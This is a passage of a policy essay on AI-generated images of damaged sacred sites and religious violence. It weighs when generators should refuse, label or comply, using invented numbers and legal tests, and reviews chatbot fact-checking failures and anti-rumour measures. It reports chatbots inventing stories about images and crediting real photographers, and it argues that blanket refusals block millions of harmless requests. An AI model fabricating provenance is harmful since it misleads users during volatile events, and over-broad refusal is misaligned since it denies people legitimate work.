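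Grok and one of the Gemini models got this case right once Full Fact had published its article, which they cited. That is encouraging, but they depended on a human fact-checker publishing first, and a fact-check may not appear before violence starts. In Cumilla, only about four hours passed between the first call to the police and the first stone-throwing.

Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models through a channel meant for developers, and said Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company checked. OpenAI objected that the testers had supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. These are fair points about what ordinary users would see. But Google ran its check after the charity had contacted it about the errors, when fact checks were already available, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemini responds in the first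 few hours after a false claim appears.

The Brennan Center's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) reports that, despite the new labels, chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images after the California law took effect. Norden told Hendrix that in the earlier tests some chatbots had made up stories about images, linking them to real events and crediting real people as the photographers. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* notes that AI companies weren't advertising their image tools for fact-checking when OpenAI released GPT-5, but people use them for it anyway.

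### Asking whether an attack has happened

Chatbots handle questions about claims better than questions about pictures. In the Brennan Center's study, all six chatbots rejected every false claim about elections, even when testers posed as believers and kept pushing, but half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

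NewsGuard's regular audits are less flattering. They use false claims that are currently in the news:

- In June 2025, 11 chatbots failed 40% of the time, counting answers that repeated a false claim and failures to answer, according to NewsGuard (2025).
- That September, Euronews reported an audit in which ten chatbots gave false information in about one answer in three. They had largely stopped declining to answer when they knew too little.
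- In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, in a test of ten claims for NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

The fall from 40% to 28% may be a real improvement, but there were few claims and they changed each time, so a couple of unusually hard ones could change the figure substantially.

According to the June audit, one reason chatbots struggle with breaking news is that false claims spread widely before reporters have published anything reliable, so a chatbot that searches the web finds many copies of the rumour and little else. Norden is more hopeful about elections because new conspiracy theories tend to reuse old themes, which chatbots have learned to reject. Recognising old themes helps much less with reports about a holy place. Rumours of a plot against al-Aqsa are at least a century old, but that doesn't make a new report of a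 fire there false, and the mosque did burn in 1969. A chatbot that rejected every report of damage to the mosque in Ujjain would have been wrong within days.

Most of this evidence also comes from American and British news. Full Fact's few examples from South Asian communities include errors. Grok and a Gemini model mistook a Green Party candidate's Bengali-language campaign video for an election victory celebration. Grok also mistook a Gujarati community event in Blackburn, in northern England, for a council meeting.

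## Where should a generative model refuse, label or comply?

An AI system should probably make most requested images of damaged sacred sites and label them as synthetic. The case for refusing is strongest when someone requests a realistic news clip that shows a named, standing mosque, temple or church under attack today. Some requests are harder to judge, such as one for a realistic film scene at a real shrine in a week when people are already fighting over it.

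### A calculation with invented numbers

A developer can estimate what refusing would achieve by multiplying five numbers:

expected deaths averted = requests × share of users who post the picture as real × chance that one such post changes an outcome × deaths if it does × share of those users who couldn't easily use another tool

The numbers here are invented because nobody knows the true values. Suppose 1,000 people ask for realistic pictures of damaged sacred sites, and ten of them post the result as real. Each post has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a riot that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and such a riot kills five people. Complying with all 1,000 requests then causes 0.05 expected deaths. But most of the ten could have used another tool. If a refusal would have stopped only two of them, refusing all 1,000 requests averts 0.01 expected deaths.

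During a flashpoint period, the same post might have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a riot. Refusing would then avert 1 death.

A blanket ban on pictures of damaged sacred sites would also block requests from novelists, teachers and many others. If it blocked a million harmless requests along with those 1,000, it would block 100 million harmless requests for every death averted. If each refusal wasted one minute of someone's time, the total would be about 190 years per death averted. At the flashpoint odds, the ban would block a million harmless requests per death averted, wasting about two years.

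*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and recommends that researchers estimate it for the filters on image generators. The tests described earlier aren't enough for this estimate because they mostly left out harmless requests.

The flashpoint figure of 1 death is probably too high, even if all its inputs are right. The ten posts may all concern the same shrine, in which case they can start only one riot between them. If each post independently has a 1 in 10 chance of starting it, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Stopping two of the ten posts lowers that to 57%, which averts about 0.4 deaths.

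Counting only deaths would also give a score of zero to the attacks in Ramu, Nasirnagar and Jaranwala, where crowds burned homes and places of worship without killing anyone.

### Which number decides the answer?

Doubling any one of these numbers doubles the result, so the number with the widest plausible range affects the result most. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their first values.

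| Input | First value | Range tried | Deaths averted per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who post the picture as real | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Chance that one such post changes an outcome | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Deaths if it does | 5 | 1 to 50 | 0.002 to 0.1 |
| Forgers who couldn't easily use another tool | 20% | 2% to 100% | 0.001 to 0.05 |

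The chance that one post changes an outcome can shift the result by a factor of 10,000, while no other input shifts it by more than a factor of 100. Unfortunately, it is also the input researchers are furthest from measuring.

A developer can partly avoid this problem by working out how likely each post would have to be to cause a riot for the blanket ban to make sense. If the developer is willing to refuse a million harmless requests to avert one death, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 10.

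Now suppose the developer refuses only realistic news clips of a named, standing site under attack today, and that 30% of the people who ask for these would post them as real. Every 1,000 refusals turn away 700 harmless users. The refusals are justified if each clip posted as real has more than about a 1 in 430,000 chance of causing a riot. The developer therefore has good reason to refuse these clips even if it is very unsure about that chance.

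Counting only the forgers who give up can understate how much harm a refusal prevents. A forger who can't get an AI picture may use old footage of a different building, which would fool fewer people who know the site. If 20% of forgers gave up and the rest switched to footage that did half as much harm, refusing would prevent 60% of the harm rather than 20%.

Labelling prevents less harm than refusal but barely inconveniences legitimate users. If a label stopped half as many forgers as a refusal, it would avert 0.005 deaths per 1,000 requests in an ordinary week, and the million harmless users would still get their pictures. That seems clearly better than the blanket ban. At the flashpoint odds, though, labelling instead of refusing would lead to 0.5 more expected deaths per 1,000 requests.

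### Four requests and the Rabat test

The calculation doesn't help a developer tell one request from another. Three existing tests might, and these four requests show where they differ:

- a realistic reconstruction of the 1969 fire at al-Aqsa Mosque, for a museum
- a devotional picture of a future Jewish Temple on the Haram al-Sharif / Temple Mount
- a film scene in which a mob burns a temple in an invented town
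- a photorealistic news clip of Ujjain's Shahi Masjid burning today

The oldest of the tests comes from human rights law. A UN treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, obliges states to prohibit advocacy of religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. In October 2012 experts brought together by OHCHR, the UN human rights office, met in Rabat, Morocco, and adopted a plan for applying that rule. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) sets out the six factors they proposed for deciding when expression is serious enough to be a crime:

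- context, meaning the social and political situation at the time
- the speaker's standing with the audience
- intent, for which negligence and recklessness are not enough
- content and form, including how provocative and direct the expression is
- extent, including how widely it spreads and whether the audience has the means to act on it
- likelihood, meaning a reasonable probability that it would succeed in inciting action against the target group, and how soon

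The experts wrote the test for courts, but OHCHR's *Threshold test on hate speech now available in 32 languages* also recommends it to social media companies for judging posts and images. The developer of an image generator has less information than a court or a social media company, because nobody has posted or seen an image when the user types a prompt. The developer can judge the content and look up the context, but mostly has to guess at the other four factors.

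The museum reconstruction and the film scene are easy to allow because neither advocates hatred of anyone. Many Muslims would find the picture of the Temple offensive, but OHCHR says restrictions should protect people from violence and discrimination, not beliefs from criticism. The answer might change if, during a war, an activist group asked for an image of the Dome of the Rock in flames with a caption promising that this would happen soon.

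This test could clear the news clip, the most dangerous of the four requests. The clip shows a fire but includes no claim about who started it and no call for revenge. Somebody who posts it to attract followers may be reckless about a riot without wanting one, and recklessness isn't enough to fail the test.

A company may still refuse to make the clip. UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center, an American non-profit, allows states to restrict some expression below the level of incitement if the limit has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. A refusal is also much milder than a criminal conviction, so a developer could use the six factors as a checklist without requiring as much proof as a court.

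The Rabat experts also complained that states often fail to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. In the Nasirnagar case, for example, police charged Rasraj Das again years after two official reports had cleared him. A rejected prompt is even weaker evidence of incitement than a post, so a developer should be wary of automatically passing such prompts to the police.

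### Riskier than what?

Developers can also compare requests by marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for analysing this risk in models that anyone can download. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The remaining steps are to look for evidence that the model adds risk, consider how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

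One of the examples Kapoor and colleagues work through, fake sexual images of real people, is close to the problem of sacred sites. People had been making such images with Photoshop for years, and a single Telegram bot had produced over 100,000. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open models added considerable risk, because users could now make pictures of a specific person without any skill.

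A forged picture of a particular local mosque raises the same problem, so the news clip of the Shahi Masjid adds the most marginal risk of the four requests. The devotional picture adds little, because printers were already selling similar scenes before the First World War. The film scene also adds little unless its temple resembles a real one. The museum reconstruction falls in between, because someone could post a realistic picture of al-Aqsa on fire as today's news.

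These answers use a world without AI as the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently say whether they use that baseline or one that includes the riskiest models already available. Against the second baseline, even the news clip adds almost no risk, because some other generator will make it. Under its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Microsoft weighs a model's uplift over "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models.

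*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes how some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI objects that a company can't easily judge a competitor's model, and that small increases in risk can go unnoticed until they add up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls the same danger a slippery slope.

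In the invented example, a company that refuses alone stops 20% of its forgers. If ten such companies, with 1,000 requests each, refused separately, they would avert 0.1 deaths in total. If all ten refused together, forgers would have to find an open model or edit a picture by hand, and perhaps 60% would fail, which would avert 0.3 deaths. A company that assumes it acts alone will therefore underestimate its effect if its decision influences the others.

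Developers rarely have good figures for either baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare the models with existing tools. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first using historical frequencies and case studies to estimate the risk without AI, then estimating how much AI adds. For sacred sites, nobody has the count of false reports that led to nothing, which the first step would require.

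The method also can't determine how much legitimate use to give up. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework doesn't provide a way to weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk.

### Imagining everyone who sends the same request

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to weigh benefits against harms. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the response that works best across all of them, as if setting a policy. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse the help. Claude should help with others even if most users have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

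Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should tell them what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if the user asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas, because that wording changes who is likely to be asking.

People who ask for images of the 1969 al-Aqsa fire are mostly students, teachers and museum staff, and those who ask for images of the future Temple are mostly believers. Someone who asks for phone footage of a named mosque burning today, with a news banner, is much more likely to want to deceive people. A media-literacy teacher might send the same prompt, but an invented mosque or a label across every frame would probably be enough for the lesson.

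Anthropic also lets businesses that build products on Claude adjust some of its defaults, such as by allowing violence in fiction. A company selling film-making software could therefore reasonably expect Claude to help with the mob scene. Anthropic tells Claude never to assume that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, and reminds it that other safeguards exist, so it needn't act as the last line of defence. The point about other safeguards is weaker for images, because private messaging apps often remove the marks that identify them as AI-generated.

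Anthropic treats counterfactual impact as one factor to weigh, but not a decisive one. In the chemical example, it says that handing over the instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude even if the user could find them elsewhere. A critic could reply that refusing only stops Claude from contributing to the harm and doesn't protect anybody. The example of the ten companies partly answers this, because refusals that each achieve little can achieve more together.

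Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also make it clear when it gives less help than the user asked for, instead of passing off a weaker answer as its best. By the same principle, an image generator that is asked for a photograph but makes a watercolour should tell the user about the change.

The obvious weakness is relying on imagined users instead of data about real ones. Two reviewers could imagine quite different groups of people sending the same prompt, and a model without information about this week's demolition in Ujjain will infer the wrong group.

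### What the tests suggest for each request

| Request | Ordinary week | Flashpoint period at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the 1969 fire | Comply, with the year visible in the picture | Offer a painting or diagram, and say why |
| Devotional picture of a future Temple | Comply and mark it as synthetic | Comply and mark it, but leave out any attack on the present buildings |
| Film scene in an invented town | Comply and mark it as synthetic | Comply if the temple doesn't resemble the disputed site |
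| News clip of a named mosque burning today | Refuse, and offer an invented mosque or a label across every frame | Refuse, and offer only an invented mosque that doesn't resemble the disputed site |

The April 2025 video in which the Temple replaces a burning Dome of the Rock falls between the devotional picture and the news clip. A generator could show the Temple without the fire, which would remove the most threatening part. This only partly solves the problem, because a Muslim viewer could still fairly ask what had happened to the Dome.

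### Why frontier-AI laws would seldom apply

Several American states have laws about the gravest risks from the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

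Most of the recent attacks fall short of even the lower number. Facebook counted two deaths and ten injuries around Digana in 2018, and nobody died in Jaranwala. The 2021 violence in Bangladesh might have reached 50, but only if enough of the injuries were serious and a regulator counted attacks in many towns as one incident.

A much deadlier riot would probably still not count, because the law also requires the model to have done one of three things:

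- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A user who asks for a fake clip and posts it doesn't involve the model in any of these. The 1969 riot in Ahmedabad, which followed a rumour about a cow, killed 633 people. A riot of that size over a synthetic video would fail the same test. An AI agent that made and posted the clip without supervision would come closest, but incitement isn't on the list of crimes.

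New York and Illinois have followed California. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version "virtually identical". Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models currently exceed that threshold, though analysts expect over 200 by 2030. A specialised image generator could easily fall below it. Even for a covered model, California's law mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it doesn't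 specify which pictures to refuse.

This isn't necessarily a fault in the laws, whose drafters were worried about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Companies can go further in their own safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but a minority also cover harms such as child sexual exploitation. To cover religious violence, a company would first have to identify it as a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

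### Stricter limits during a flashpoint period

The main argument for temporary limits is that they turn away few harmless users. In the invented example, refusing 1,000 requests about one disputed site turns away 990 harmless users and averts up to one death. The blanket ban turns away 100 million for the same result in ordinary weeks. A short limit on one site also fits OHCHR's principle that a restriction should be the least intrusive measure available.

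A forger could easily get around a temporary limit by planning ahead, for example by making a clip of the Shahi Masjid in August and posting it in September. This is a good reason to refuse realistic news clips all year and use temporary limits only for pictures that are usually harmless. Those limits would still stop people who act on impulse and hinder a forger who needs the picture to match that week's barricades and half-removed domes.

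Some outbreaks would also come as a surprise. A company following the news might have expected trouble in four of the seven South Asian reports compared earlier: Bangladesh in 1990, Cumilla during Durga Puja, and Sambhal and Nagpur, where the disputes were public. No comparable public dispute seems to have preceded the attacks in Ramu, Nasirnagar or Jaranwala. Even four is generous, because Cumilla counts only if every festival is treated as a flashpoint, and a company that did this would have limits in force somewhere almost every day. The 1990 riots in Bangladesh were over a mosque in India, so a limit would also have to cover requests about the site from users anywhere.

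Someone would have to declare the flashpoint period. Governments know when a demolition or court-ordered survey will happen, but they are often parties to the dispute. Officials in Ujjain had already banned filming near the mosque, and the power to restrict synthetic pictures would have given them more control over what residents saw. AI companies have less at stake locally, but they may know very little about the place, as Facebook's record in Burmese and Sinhala shows.

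Local organisations are often quicker than platforms to spot false reports. Those in Myanmar noticed the chain messages of 2017 before Facebook acted. But they can also be partisan. In 1929 the Society for the Protection of the Moslem Holy Places spread the claim that Jews planned to take over al-Aqsa mosque.

Officials and local groups could propose a flashpoint period, but the company would make the decision under published criteria, such as a recent killing or a scheduled demolition. The limit on images could expire after a week unless the company renewed it. If the company immediately announced that it had restricted pictures of a mosque, residents might conclude that an attack was coming. But a secret limit is hard to challenge, so the company could publish each decision a few weeks later.

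Treating religions equally is a harder problem. If companies restrict pictures only where violence seems likely, a community whose members riot gets more protection than one that is just as offended but stays calm, which could reward threats. Reviewers are also much more likely to recognise al-Aqsa than a Buddhist temple in Ramu. The UN Human Rights Committee, as quoted by OHCHR, says that laws against religious insult must not favour one religion over another. This is a good principle for companies too, although the treaty behind it doesn't bind them as it binds states.

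A fairer rule would cover every place of worship in the affected area, so a limit in Ujjain would apply to the Mahakaleshwar Temple as well as the Shahi Masjid. It would also depend on the likely harm to people, not on how offended they were. The limits would still affect some religions more often than others, because disputes are not evenly spread.

Temporary limits also tend to apply when people most want the pictures. An artist commenting on a demolition will want to publish while it is happening. Jews have particular reason to picture the Temple on Tisha B'Av, and in 1929 that fast fell about a week before the riots. A limit on all pictures of the Temple during tense weeks would therefore interfere with worship much more than its short duration suggests.

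Limits on realistic images would also hinder reporters. People in Ujjain had good reason to want to see what the mosque would look like after the approved work, because the measurements officials gave were so confusing. A realistic picture without the domes would have shown them, but someone could have posted it as proof that demolition had gone further than agreed. A labelled plan would have informed residents almost as well, with much less risk. Any limit should apply only to making pictures, so that residents can still upload a real photograph of the damage and ask a chatbot about it.

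## What works in the hours after a false report spreads?

In Cumilla in 2021, people began throwing stones about four hours after the first call to the police, and few responses to a false report work that fast. Limits on forwarding messages do, because they are already in place when the report appears, but they only slow its spread. Social media companies have sometimes taken days to remove posts, and it is unclear whether cutting off the internet calms a crowd. Local projects that check rumours look more promising, although most of the evidence comes from the people who run them.

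Researchers have tested what some of these measures do to the spread of messages. They know much less about the effect on violence.

| Measure | How soon it can act | Evidence on the spread of messages | Evidence on violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding limits | Already in place | A simulation and WhatsApp's own count | None |
| Quick replies to false posts | Minutes to hours | A field experiment | None |
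| Removing posts | Hours to days | Descriptions of individual cases | One study of a German law, over years |
| Internet shutdowns | Hours | Little | Correlations |
| Local rumour-checking | Hours to days | The organisers' own surveys | Descriptions only |

### Forwarding limits

WhatsApp originally let people forward a message to up to 256 chats at once. It cut the limit to 20 and then to five, starting with India in 2018. In 2019 it began putting a double arrow on messages that people had forwarded many times. Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020) announced that users could now forward those messages to only one chat at a time. MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) reported that the aim was to slow viral messages enough to give accurate information time to reach people.

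Two weeks later WhatsApp said that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). The number could fall that far even if just as many people were forwarding. If everyone who used to send such a message to five chats now sent it to one, it would fall by 80%. WhatsApp also couldn't read the messages, so it couldn't know how many of the missing ones were false.

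Fewer copies could still matter a great deal. Suppose one person in 20 forwards an alarming video, and each chat has ten other members. Someone who forwards it to five chats reaches 50 people, of whom 2.5 on average pass it on, so the video keeps spreading. With a limit of one chat, the average falls to 0.5 and the video soon dies out. But in a group of 250, one forward still produces about 12 new forwarders. The one-chat limit also applies only after people have forwarded a message many times, and a new rumour about a local temple could spread through a village before then.

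Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the earlier forwarding limits. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, tracked the images people posted there, and linked any two groups that shared a member. The Indian data covered 5,839 groups and 362,739 users. They then modelled a false message as an infection that starts with one random user, who sends it to some groups. Everyone in those groups is exposed, and each person has some chance of forwarding it to at most 5, 20 or 256 more groups.

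Lower forwarding limits slowed the message at least tenfold, but a catchy enough message still reached the whole network. Melo and colleagues also ran a version that used the real gaps between postings of the same image. Even with the five-group limit, 60% of the Indian users received the message within 200 minutes, less time than the police had in Cumilla.

The simulation probably overstates how fast items spread in private chats. Many members of the public groups were strangers, and the Indian groups had a lot of automated, spam-like posting, which shortens the gaps between messages. Melo and colleagues suggest switching off forwarding for an item while many people have seen it but few have passed it on. WhatsApp would have to recognise the item first, which encryption makes difficult.

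If WhatsApp could detect false reports, the first to catch would be those already debunked. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, found that a significant portion of the misinformation in Indian and Brazilian public groups appeared there after fact-checkers had debunked it. They propose a way for WhatsApp to flag such items without breaking encryption. Barooah made a similar proposal after the lynchings of 2018.

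### Removing posts

Since 2018 Facebook has removed false claims that could contribute to imminent violence. But a real video can also provoke a crowd, and one from India became a test case for the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions.

On 12 April 2023 a Hindu procession passed through Sambalpur, a town in the eastern Indian state of Odisha. The Oversight Board's *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2023) describes a video in which someone on a balcony throws a stone at the procession and the crowd stones the building in return, amid chants that can mean "hit" or "beat". In the violence that followed, people reportedly set shops on fire and one person died. The state government imposed a curfew and shut down the internet.

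Four days after the procession, police asked Meta to remove a copy of the video. The caption was meant to raise awareness, which Meta's rules normally allow. Meta decided to remove the post anyway because its own staff confirmed the danger, the post was going viral, and it was attracting comments that broke the rules. On 17 April Meta added the video to a matching bank, a system that finds identical or nearly identical copies, and set the bank to delete every copy worldwide, whatever the caption.

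Most of the Board's members accepted the blanket removal because the violence was continuing. They said it should have a time limit, and would welcome limiting such measures to the area at risk. But the bank was still removing copies months later. A minority objected that the video showed incitement but wasn't necessarily incitement itself. They thought also deleting news reports and condemnations was disproportionate and could endanger vulnerable people.

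We can't tell from this case whether removing the video prevented any violence, because the state kept the curfew and the internet shutdown in place until 23 April. For most of a week, many residents could neither go out nor watch the video.

In Britain in 2024 the false report was about a person, but crowds attacked mosques. On 29 July a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport, in north-west England, and posts wrongly identified him as a Muslim asylum seeker. Police disputed this at noon the next day, but riots began that day. On 1 August a judge allowed the suspect's name to be published to quell the disorder, but the riots continued until 7 August.

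The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) examines three Facebook posts from that week. One called on people to smash mosques. The other two were probably AI-generated images. In one, a giant white man chases Muslim men, and text over the picture gives a time and place for a protest in Newcastle. In the other, four Muslim men, one holding a knife, chase a crying toddler past the Houses of Parliament.

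Users reported all three posts, but Meta's automated systems left them up. No one at Meta reviewed them until the Board selected the cases, which it announced that December. Meta then removed the written post but defended its decision to keep both images up. It said the first contained no threat or clear target, and the second referred to the particular Muslim "man or men" falsely blamed for the Southport attack. The Board overruled Meta on both images. It pointed out that the second showed four attackers instead of one, in London instead of Southport.

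The danger came from the time and place. Nobody would mistake the giant for news, so a fact-checker would have had nothing to correct and an "AI-generated" label would have added little.

Meta designated Britain a high-risk location on 6 August, a day before the riots ended. The Board called this too late and asked for criteria that would trigger crisis measures immediately. Fact-checking seems to have been quicker. Meta says it labelled several posts that misnamed the attacker and made such posts less visible within hours. It has since begun replacing professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write. The Board recommended that Meta keep comparing the two, especially for false claims that could endanger people.

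The Board judges whether a post broke the rules and created a risk, but it doesn't measure what would have happened if Meta had removed the post sooner. The study of Germany's NetzDG law described earlier comes closer to an evaluation, but it measured the law's effect over years.

### Shutting down the internet

*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) reports that state governments in India have ordered about half of the world's known network shutdowns. HuffPost India cites a count of 349 shutdowns in the country between 2012 and 2019. Governments often present these shutdowns as a way to stop misinformation, according to *(Dis)information Blackouts* (Shah, 2021).

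Rydzak found that internet shutdowns in India were much more strongly associated with increases in violent protest than in peaceful protest. His explanation is that a peaceful march takes more communication and coordination than a riot, so people who can't organise a march turn to violence. If so, shutdowns should disrupt organised protests much more than leaderless ones, but he found only weak effects on either.

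The association could also arise because officials cut off the internet when they expect trouble. In a hypothetical example, they do so only on days when the chance of a riot would otherwise be 40%, and the shutdown lowers it to 30%. On other days the chance is 2%. Riots would then be 15 times as common on shutdown days, even though each shutdown made a riot less likely.

The German outages that Müller and Schwarz studied largely avoid this problem, and their results suggest that a shutdown could help. But residents might take a deliberate shutdown, unlike an accidental outage, as a sign that their government expects violence. People who can't get any news may also be more likely to believe what a neighbour tells them.

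*Disconnecting Dissent*, a later study that builds on Rydzak's with new data, reports that research on shutdowns is still scarce, although governments justify them as a way to reduce violence. It cites work on the Syrian civil war in which shutdowns coincided with more deaths and more state repression. An army may cut communications because it is about to attack, so the Syrian figures are weak evidence about the effect of a shutdown in a town where police are trying to stop a riot.

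The harms of internet shutdowns are easier to establish. Human Rights Watch reports that 96% of India's internet subscribers connect by phone, so cutting off mobile internet affects nearly all of them. Some people must confirm their identity online to collect subsidised grain, so a shutdown could leave their families hungry for days. ICNL, a non-profit that works on civil society law, adds that blackouts cripple local media. After a false report of desecration, local journalists are among the few people who can visit the shrine and publish a picture of it intact.

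### Checking rumours locally

In 2012 and early 2013, massacres in Kenya's Tana Delta killed about 170 people. The violence was between the Orma, who are Muslim and mostly herd cattle, and the Pokomo, who are mostly Christian farmers. The Sentinel Project, a Canadian organisation, concluded that rumours had added to the fear on both sides. In October 2013 it launched a service called Una Hakika, Swahili for "Are you sure?"

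Residents could report a rumour anonymously by text message, phone call, email or website. Staff checked it with village volunteers, community leaders, the police and other sources, then sent out their findings. *Una Hakika* (Boyd, Green and colleagues, 2015) counts 369 investigations and interventions in two years, about one every two days. By the end, the service had 1,591 subscribers, about one in 15 adult phone users in the area.

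In August 2015 a fisherman disappeared near the village of Nduru, and people suspected murder. The rumour took five days to cross the delta. It reached Kipao a day later than neighbouring Ngao because the two were in conflict and exchanged little news. By the fifth day somebody had found the man's body, and the authorities were using Una Hakika to send out accurate information and appeal for calm. A rumour that spreads this slowly is much easier to counter than Foyez Ahmed's video from Cumilla, which drew a crowd of hundreds within about two hours.

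Surveys in January 2014 and September 2015 suggest that people became better informed. Residents said that news from neighbouring villages and the rest of the county reached them three or four days sooner than before. About one in ten named Una Hakika as their most trusted source, and only radio and television were named more often. In a separate text-message survey, users gave it 8.5 out of 10 for preventing the spread of rumours, but only 28% of those asked replied, and satisfied users were probably more likely to reply.

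None of this shows that the project prevented killings. The Sentinel Project ran both the service and the surveys, and Boyd and colleagues don't compare the delta with a similar area that lacked the service. Violence between the two groups fell, but a large government security force had stopped the massacres before the project began. Reprisal attacks and some murders followed in the late summer of 2015. Boyd and colleagues claim only "modest advances" against this violence.

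Boyd and colleagues also think some residents spread false reports to get police protection. In March 2015, people said that strangers were planting bombs near Ngao, a Pokomo village, and the police set up a camp there. A report then came from Kipao, an Orma village, that the government was collaborating with Ngao. Boyd and colleagues warn against dismissing such reports, since any of them could be true, and say that people tended to calm down when they saw staff investigating.

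The mixed neighbourhood groups in the Indian town of Bhiwandi had a similar advantage, because their members already knew whom to ask when they heard a rumour. But nobody set up the groups as an experiment, so the evidence for them is only descriptive.

One field experiment supports replying quickly to false posts, at least on social media. *Online Community-led Dialogue Reduces Spread of Misinformation by 82%*, a 2025 press release from Press Portal, describes teams that replied to posts with comments they call "standard truth queries". Posts assigned to receive these comments got 77% fewer likes and 82% fewer reposts than others, and the effect was largest when the comments came quickly.

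These effects are very large, and a press release naturally presents results favourably. The figures also measure likes and reposts, not what people believed or did. In a private WhatsApp group, only a member could do the same, not a team of strangers.

### Labels and three-hour deadlines

On 10 February 2026 India's technology ministry extended the country's rules for online platforms to cover synthetic media, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that platforms now have three hours, instead of 36, to take down unlawful material after they receive notice. For sensitive complaints, such as those about nudity or impersonation, the limit is two hours instead of 24.

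Platforms must also ensure that permitted AI-made content has a clear label and traceable metadata. DW reports that the labels must be permanent, which is hard to guarantee because people have easily cropped or blurred out visible marks.

A three-hour deadline would have fitted within the four hours available in Cumilla, but it starts only when somebody notifies the platform, and police in Odisha took four days to send that notice. The new rules were in force in September 2026, when, according to police, posts helped draw the crowd in Ujjain.

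The EU's AI Act relies on disclosure. Article 50 requires companies that provide generators to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Businesses and public bodies that publish a deepfake must say that it is one, though the duty is lighter for obviously artistic or fictional work. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026.

The duty to disclose a deepfake doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who generated a picture of the local mosque on fire and sent it to relatives wouldn't have to label it. The generator's hidden mark should still be in the file, but the relatives would have to think to check for it.

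### When the inflammatory post is true

Rules against inflaming religious feeling can apply to true reports as easily as to false ones. A genuine video of a crowd burning a church may enrage people more than a fake would, and the police who failed to stop the fire may be the ones asking platforms to remove the video. According to DW, Indian authorities can order platforms to remove anything illegal under Indian law, including laws on public order. A platform with three hours to decide and nobody at the scene has a strong incentive to delete the video before checking whether it is real.

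When the government orders a post taken down, the person who posted it may never learn why. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes two routes under India's Information Technology Act. Section 69A allows blocking orders on specified grounds, and Section 79 targets unlawful content. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reports that the rules don't require anyone to tell users about takedown orders, but that a High Court held that natural justice requires it.

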